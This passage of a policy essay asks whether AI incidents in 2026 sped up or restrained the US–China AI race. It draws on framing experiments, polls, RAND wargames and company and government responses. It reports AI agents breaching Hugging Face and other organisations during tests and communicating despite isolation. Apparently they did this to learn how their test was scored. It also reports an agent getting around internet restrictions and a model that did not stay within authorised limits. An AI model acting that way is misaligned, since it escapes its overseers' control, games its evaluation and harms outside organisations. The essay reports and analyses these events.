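Some people who promoted the race wanted neither contracts nor fewer rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a group of allied countries to stay ahead by restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's policy on China. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

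Concern about a danger can also turn into concern about a rival without an accident. According to Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American officials in 2021 and 2022 worried at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, but later focused on the risk that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

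The Trump administration kept the race frame but drew different conclusions from it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration annoyed national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of some chips to China. If the same frame can support both restricting and resuming chip sales, it cannot explain the choice between them. Who held office, and whom they listened to, probably mattered more.

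### The argument for giving up safety rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief rests on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow developers a lot, and that moving faster without rules makes the country safer overall.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules may disappear within a year. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Weaker oversight gives everyone, including adversaries, easier access to tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

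The shrinking gap is a good argument against permanently sacrificing safety for a temporary lead, but it gives little reason to expect governments to relax. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is close behind, so a smaller gap could make a government hurry more.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that the race has no finish line because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, though that lead depends more on factories and practical skill than on published ideas.

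They also think the race frame may create the race it describes, by setting off a security dilemma. The frame also gives laboratories an excuse to neglect safety. But once each government is reacting to the other's spending, changing the vocabulary might not be enough to stop them.

In a 2023 TIME article, Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person decides to run because he thinks he can run more carefully than someone else in the crowd. A state in Tan's model of the AI race reasons the same way when it trusts its own precautions more than those of its rival. Grace thinks talk of an arms race encourages researchers and investors who have much more to gain than the public from coming first.

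Framing a policy as necessary to compete with China does not always get it passed. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that without it America would lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### What experiments have measured

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy. The best test of how officials respond to them is a field experiment that Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran with a think tank in late 2021. They emailed one of six messages, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the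 think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the background message, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices had engaged with the background message, about 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story.

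Schiff and Schiff (2024) found in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to present an accident as a safety failure, since it suggests that the race story has no automatic advantage in getting attention. But the study measured interest by clicks on emailed links, which don't show that a legislator would vote for a rule. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, and *How new issues become polarized*, a later study that surveyed 129 state legislators, examines whether AI policy is losing the bipartisan character it seemed to have at first.

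An older experiment came closer to measuring support for a race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019, drew on a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults. All read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

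The call to stay ahead had little effect on support for either military investment or cooperation with China. The Musk article lowered support for more military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article warned of the same danger but had no clear effect.

The Musk result is weak evidence. The researchers compared three articles on two questions, which makes six comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one of them will look significant by luck. The experiment also cannot show what the race frame does, because even the people who read no article had just been told about an arms race.

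Many respondents wanted both a stronger military AI programme and cooperation. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05). People who had read the Musk article were more likely to see the policies as alternatives, so explaining the trade-off may matter more than describing the danger.

No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether describing AI as a race with China changes support for regulating AI or slowing it down. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a different framing in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment, and the positive account lowered support for regulating AI. Framing could therefore affect views on AI policy, but nobody knows whether mentioning a rival would have an effect of similar size.

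*Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged invented policies whose features varied at random. It compared safety with innovation as the aim of regulation, but did not test a race frame. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. An accident that made AI seem riskier might therefore raise support, though the finding is only a correlation.

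RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll paid for by a coalition of artists who want limits on AI. TIME had reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without rules.

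These results don't contradict each other, since someone can care about leadership and still accept some risk of losing it. Voters of different parties also respond differently to the race frame. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. The race frame does not seem to have persuaded most voters to give up safety rules. If it has sped up American policy, it has probably done so by persuading officials.

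### What strategy games add

Researchers can use a strategy game to present experienced people with a crisis that has not happened yet. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players act as the United States, China or a company such as Alphabet or Baidu, and all try to develop radically transformative AI. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years wrote in 2024 that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but the agreements were fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. This evidence is limited to the facilitators' observations, and it can't show whether a frame causes a race, because every team starts out aiming to build the technology.

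A later set of exercises came closer to giving the same accident two explanations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND began in the spring of 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

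Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond forcefully and prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States could not do both, because mobilising against China would make close cooperation very difficult.

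So the same deaths could lead to confrontation or cooperation, depending on whom the players blamed. This partly supports the claim that framing matters, but whether China attacked is a question of fact, so framing would matter most during the week when nobody knew the answer. The players also found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, and a government could take those before settling who was to blame.

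In another RAND scenario, players heard the same facts and still disagreed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then said it had reached AGI and asked for government help. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. The players' existing priorities seem to have mattered more than anything in the briefing.

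The RAND team changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between sessions but did not randomly assign different explanations to different groups. The reports record what players said but do not measure how much a frame changed their decisions. Role-play also has no voters, lobbyists or contracts, so it leaves out most of the interests that might override a good argument.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise, held in April 2025, that combined a possible loss of control at an American laboratory with signs that China might have developed AGI. This is very close to the situation in which an accident could speed up a race. But everyone faced the same scenario, and the institute did not publish a count of what the teams chose. No published experiment seems to have compared responses to an AI accident framed as part of a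 race with responses to the same accident framed another way.

### The case that the rivalry comes first

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the race frame is incomplete but says "the competition itself is real" (Roll Call, *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties*, 2026). American chip restrictions and China's responses already reinforce each other, according to Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race*. Chinese officials could tell from the restrictions alone, without reading any American speeches, that Washington was trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

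On this view, people talk about a race because they are in one. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, Google's managers did not need a politician to tell them that a competitor was winning users, and they changed their tolerance of risk within weeks. The states in Tan's model also race without anyone persuading them. Even a frame that serves a company's interests may be accurate.

Like companies, a congressional commission on China has described a race. In 2024 it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote the commission but disagree with its advice.

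Real competition explains why governments find the race frame believable, but it explains less about which policies they choose. Biden and Trump faced the same rival, yet Biden added safety rules and Trump removed them. China's 1964 nuclear test was a real advance by a hostile power, and it helped produce a treaty. Khawam says people have used the race to "unlock" policies that deserve a separate debate, such as overriding state AI laws. A government could believe everything the companies say about China and still require them to test their systems.

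### How to tell the explanations apart

If the rivalry drives policy, the response should follow the rival's actual position. Suppose inspectors confirmed that China had stopped training its most advanced models, giving the United States less reason to hurry. If the United States slowed down while its politicians were still talking about a race, the talk had only described the incentives. If it kept the same pace, something at home was probably driving it. The missile gap was a test of this kind, and the American build-up continued after intelligence had disproved the gap.

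If framing has its own effect, a different explanation should change the response even when the rival stays the same. Researchers could look for two governments in similar positions whose leaders explained the same accident differently. They would have to record the explanations before either government chose a policy, because leaders often pick a frame to justify what they have already decided.

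Researchers can test the role of interests by comparing what companies and agencies ask for before and after an accident in budget requests, testimony and comments on draft rules. If a company asks for the same tax break or exemption both times and changes only the reason it gives, it is using the accident to justify something it already wanted. If it starts to ask for something new that would cost it money, such as an outside inspection of its own systems, interests are a weaker explanation.

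An experiment could test framing more directly. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups. Two would read about an AI accident and two would not, and one group in each pair would also read that China was close behind. Everyone would then say whether they supported a six-month pause. With support near 50 per cent, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each. Testing whether the race frame's effect is five points larger after an accident than without one would take about 3,100 in each group, or roughly 12,500 altogether. A survey of the public would still be weak evidence of how the officials who decide would respond, so the researchers would need to repeat it with legislators or their staff, where they could detect only larger effects.

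## How states and companies responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 came fairly close to a real-world test of whether a warning shot speeds up a technology race. AI systems built by American companies broke into other organisations' computers, the companies admitted it, and rivals and governments had several months to interpret the accidents. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some of their training, and Congress had passed no law in response. The United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not said what would count as one.

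### What happened

In April, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had performed strongly in hacking tests. Nothing had gone wrong, but according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*, officials in Washington were soon citing the model as evidence that AI was changing the speed and scale of cyberattacks.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how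 their test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Later that month OpenAI said that its agents had probed American government websites. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

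These incidents were mainly evidence of danger. The systems had escaped their owners' control during the owners' own tests, and no foreign enemy was involved. But a model that can break into a well-defended company is also impressive, so a Chinese developer could read the same reports as evidence of how far ahead the Americans were.

### The companies

OpenAI acted first, pausing internal work on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 7 August wherever that work did not meet tighter security controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and two days later it began releasing a version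 that refuses advanced hacking requests.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the agent that had reached the outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites.

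On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the clearest case of restraint by any company in 2026, because the model had a planned release date. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the August pause delayed Astra's release to customers.

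Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. This probably went further than its own rules required. In February it had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the August announcement and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

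On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

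Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because Meta had delayed its own model without one. The two companies that had disclosed break-ins by their own models made the firmest promise. Even that promise covered inspection and set no limit on speed, and evaluators who can only watch and report do not slow a company down unless somebody acts on their reports.

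OpenAI also said in mid-September that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. This could matter because most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies that caused them, and a company that reports its accidents while its competitors stay silent will look the most dangerous.

Spending did not slow. In the spring, before the breach, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, most of it driven by AI, up from $410 billion the year before. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These increases would count as a sprint if the accidents had caused them, but nothing suggests that they did. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

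### Washington

President Trump first responded by rejecting a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). On 26 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

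In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a competitor with a long lead can take more care. Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He said that the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead, and that the leader in a race should not open up its technology to the other side.

Three days later he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation. The accord went further than Trump's position two weeks earlier. It probably changed less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already promised to let evaluators in. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,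 in charge of a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

Members of Congress were asking for a faster response before anyone knew of the Hugging Face breach. In May, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued that the government should deploy the most advanced AI for defence faster than attackers could deploy theirs. The federal agency that protects civilian networks had lost about 1,000 staff since January 2025, and he and the Republican Don Bacon also wanted to rebuild it.

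On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar request in a letter to Clayton. They wanted the government to speed up the development and use of defensive AI and to set strong security standards for agents that act on their own, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The first request would increase demand for AI, as MIRI's argument about backlash would suggest, while the second would restrict how companies build and use it. Walkinshaw's remarks in May show that the idea behind the first request predates the July breach.

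Some of the incidents in the letter were also weaker evidence than the breach. In one, the Chinese model Qwen tried to connect to a server in China while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it. The senators acknowledged that this did not prove malicious intent, and the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026).

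The letter also came after a week of technical failures that may have had nothing to do with AI. A fault stopped all flights in the United States for hours, Microsoft's email went down, and a software problem disrupted banking at JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI might be responsible, citing an acquaintance in the technology industry whom he would not name. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had said the day before that there was "no possible way" the aviation agency's AI system was involved, and officials had traced the flight problem to a router upgrade in Arkansas. Microsoft attributed its email failure to work on its network.

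Whatever their cause, the failures seem to have added to the pressure on the White House. KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that the failures led Trump to replace his cyber director. People had blamed AI for them before engineers finished explaining what happened. By contrast, no law had followed the July breach, although OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind it.

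Congress was still drafting legislation in early December. Members had proposed federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems, but they had not agreed on which to pass or whether federal rules should override state rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Democrats had won both chambers on 3 November but would not take control until January.

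A bill requiring tests of the most advanced models would go well beyond what the White House asked Congress for in March, which was legislation on protecting children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. If the new Congress passes such a bill, the election will deserve some of the credit, and the accidents may too.

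### Beijing

Chinese officials accused Amodei of fearmongering, but they were not denying that AI is dangerous. His essay had called for a global slowdown and also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Stan notes that Amodei wanted Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad (*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

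Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September in response that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI worldwide. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China.

Amodei's position is consistent, because a longer lead would let American companies slow down without losing the race, and chip controls are a way to lengthen it. But the plan would also require China to accept staying behind while American companies slow down. The Chinese government had an obvious interest in calling the plan containment, and that description was fairly accurate for the chip controls. Leaving them out might have made the essay more welcome in Beijing but less so in Washington.

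Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes most of the Chinese hardware for training AI, made the remark that sounds most like a call for a sprint. On 17 September he told reporters that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Xu thought American companies had so much computing power that they could perceive risks Chinese companies could not, and that the Chinese might have to build stronger models before they could perceive those risks too. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* also quotes him as calling for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

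Xu treated the American accidents as evidence that the Americans were ahead and suggested catching up as the remedy, though he did not say the accidents had given China an opening. His premise may be right, and an Oxford researcher quoted by Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, agreed with it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can learn from a competitor's accident without repeating it. Soviet engineers, for example, could learn about fallout from the American nuclear test that irradiated a Japanese fishing boat. Huawei also sells the equipment that faster development would require, although Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet Chinese demand.

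There is little sign that Chinese companies sped up. In November Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, while Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), an analyst at Counterpoint Research blames the slowdown on American chip restrictions, so the companies may have wanted to speed up but been unable to.

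The Chinese government, meanwhile, was drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents. China has usually deployed AI quickly while writing binding rules for it, so the draft is not clearly a response to the American accidents. It does cover a similar danger, since the government's concerns include agents that evade controls or attack outside systems. Xi also said at both of his autumn meetings with Trump that AI should remain under human control.

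### From Washington to Shenzhen

The talks between American and Chinese officials in 2026 were partly a resumption of earlier discussions about AI. The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks between the US and China on AI resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington that week, while Trump was publicly refusing to slow down. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private discussions with Trump's public position.

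At the end of the visit both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the channel had no starting date and that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share.

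A channel for warnings is comparable to the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, which also limited nobody's weapons. It could still be useful if an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced this uncertainty for a week. But a government can only pass on a warning once somebody has told it what happened, and OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to identify its own agents.

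Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a slightly wider purpose on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Walkinshaw, who in May had wanted to outpace attackers, was also calling for talks. He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, 2026).

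Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for something similar in September, but the more immediate cause seems to have been the scandal over alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive, which had embarrassed the officials responsible for chip exports. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the Treasury helped to tighten the restrictions while also leading the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

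The two presidents met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a word he had repeatedly rejected in September. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

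Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained what counts as a major operation or how either would check on the other. A person's sign-off at the end of an automated process might satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

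Bessent did not think the agreement would affect the race. In the same interview, quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he said "We must stay ahead", and claimed that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He was wrong about the attacks of 2026, because American models carried out the best-documented break-ins of that year, as their makers had admitted.

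### Sprint, restraint or neither

The table compares the main responses with what was planned or in place before the July breach. A response counts as restraint only if it limits the actor's own development or use of AI.

| Response | Before the breach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Training under way | Restraint, temporary |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Pledge to pause weakened in February | Restraint, for several weeks |
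| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Release due in October (plan dates from after the breach) | Restraint |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No such promise | Weak restraint |
| Spending on data centres | About $725 billion planned | Above plan, but no known link to the accidents |
| White House accord, September | Trump opposed to new rules | Weak restraint, voluntary |
| Senators' letter, November | Similar call for defensive AI in May | Neither; asks for speed and for limits |
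| Chip rule, November | Looser controls on remote access | Neither; limits a rival |
| Chinese standard for AI agents | Other binding AI rules | Neither until adopted |
| US–China incident channel | Talks in 2024 | Neither; nobody has to slow down |
| Human control of military AI, November | Agreement on nuclear weapons in 2024 | Restraint, so far only in words |

None of the responses in the table is clearly a sprint. The closest case outside the table is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new body that Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. But Hegseth had been pushing for more drones since early 2025, and nothing connects his plan to accidents in company laboratories.

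Most of the restraint came from the companies, and it was temporary or voluntary. Still, there was more of it than one would expect if warnings change little. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a model it could have sold, and Anthropic stopped some of its training six months after reserving the right to continue. The evidence from Congress and from spending is more consistent with the view that warnings change little. People who had wanted defensive AI in May still wanted it in November, and investment continued, apparently unaffected.

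There is also some support for the view that shocks restrain races, in the same limited form as in the Cold War. The companies changed particular practices, such as how they ran dangerous tests, but continued to compete. Wilkinson and colleagues expected coordination to be easiest when a disaster hurts all the great powers equally. The break-ins that the companies disclosed did not hurt them all equally, and both governments kept talking about who was ahead.

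Framing mattered less than in the invented accident at the waterworks, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves identified the culprits. It mattered more in the debate over what to do next. Amodei presented the danger as a reason both to slow down and to restrict China. Officials in Washington objected to slowing down, and officials in Beijing objected to the restrictions. Bessent then left the American accidents out of his account, which made it easier to present faster American development as a defence. Technology companies have often used the race to argue against regulation, but here two of the leading companies were asking for a slower pace and the government was resisting.

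### Did the accidents slow their owners and spur their rivals?

In Tan's model, an accident makes the state that had it less eager to deploy, but makes a rival more eager if the rival blames that state's carelessness. The first effect fits 2026 reasonably well, since OpenAI and Anthropic had the accidents and did most of the pausing. The pauses came within weeks, without a law or a treaty, probably because a company that loses control of its agents faces angry victims and possible lawsuits whatever its competitors do.

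There is less evidence for the second half of the prediction. Among American companies, Meta delayed a model and Google limited access to its new one. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, during OpenAI's troubles, but there is no published schedule to show whether it hurried. In China, the leading companies seem to have slowed for lack of chips. Xu's remark is the only well-known statement close to the prediction, but his reason was that Chinese models were too weak to have such accidents. He did not claim that Chinese engineers were more careful.

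One explanation is that nobody could safely blame a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents within a few months, so each had reason to doubt its own precautions as well as the other's. In Tan's model, these doubts would barely change the pressure to go first, but both companies slowed some of their work. The model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams choose how careful to be, explains this better.

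American officials blamed China, and Bessent argued that hacking by Chinese models was a reason for American laboratories to continue their work. But his government had long believed that the United States must stay ahead, so this argument probably changed little.

A simpler explanation is that a rival can exploit a pause only if it notices the pause in time and is able to use it. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered only part of its training. A Chinese company short of chips could not have done much in that time, and might not have learned of the pause until it was nearly over. Competitors would have been more tempted to take advantage if OpenAI had stopped all development for a year, but there is no evidence from 2026 about what they would have done.

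### Other causes, and too little time

Several things happened at once in the autumn of 2026, and any of them could explain part of the response. Trump moved from "no brakes" to "joint guardrails" in under two months. In that time his party lost both chambers of Congress, voters in both parties turned against unlimited construction of data centres, and the November outages made technology front-page news. He also had a trade truce with China to protect, due to expire on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an analyst who thought he "desperately needed a win", and a promise of guardrails without details may have been an easy way to get one.

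The companies' safety and commercial motives are just as hard to separate. A model that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even in a year without accidents. The Hugging Face breach may have made OpenAI's managers more willing to take the test results seriously, but only they could confirm that, and they have a reason to give the more flattering account.

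It is also too early to judge governments by what they have done since July. Five months after Castle Bravo, governments had not agreed to any halt, though one came later. Within five months of Chernobyl, they had adopted two conventions. By early December 2026, about five months after the Hugging Face breach, Washington and Beijing had a channel with no starting date and an unwritten understanding, which is more than governments had achieved at that point after Bravo but less than after Chernobyl.

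None of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed anyone. They embarrassed companies and cost them money, so they are weak evidence of how governments would behave after a disaster with many deaths. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he expects fatal AI mistakes to recur in war until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error might start or prolong a war, because they still have few concrete scenarios to plan around.
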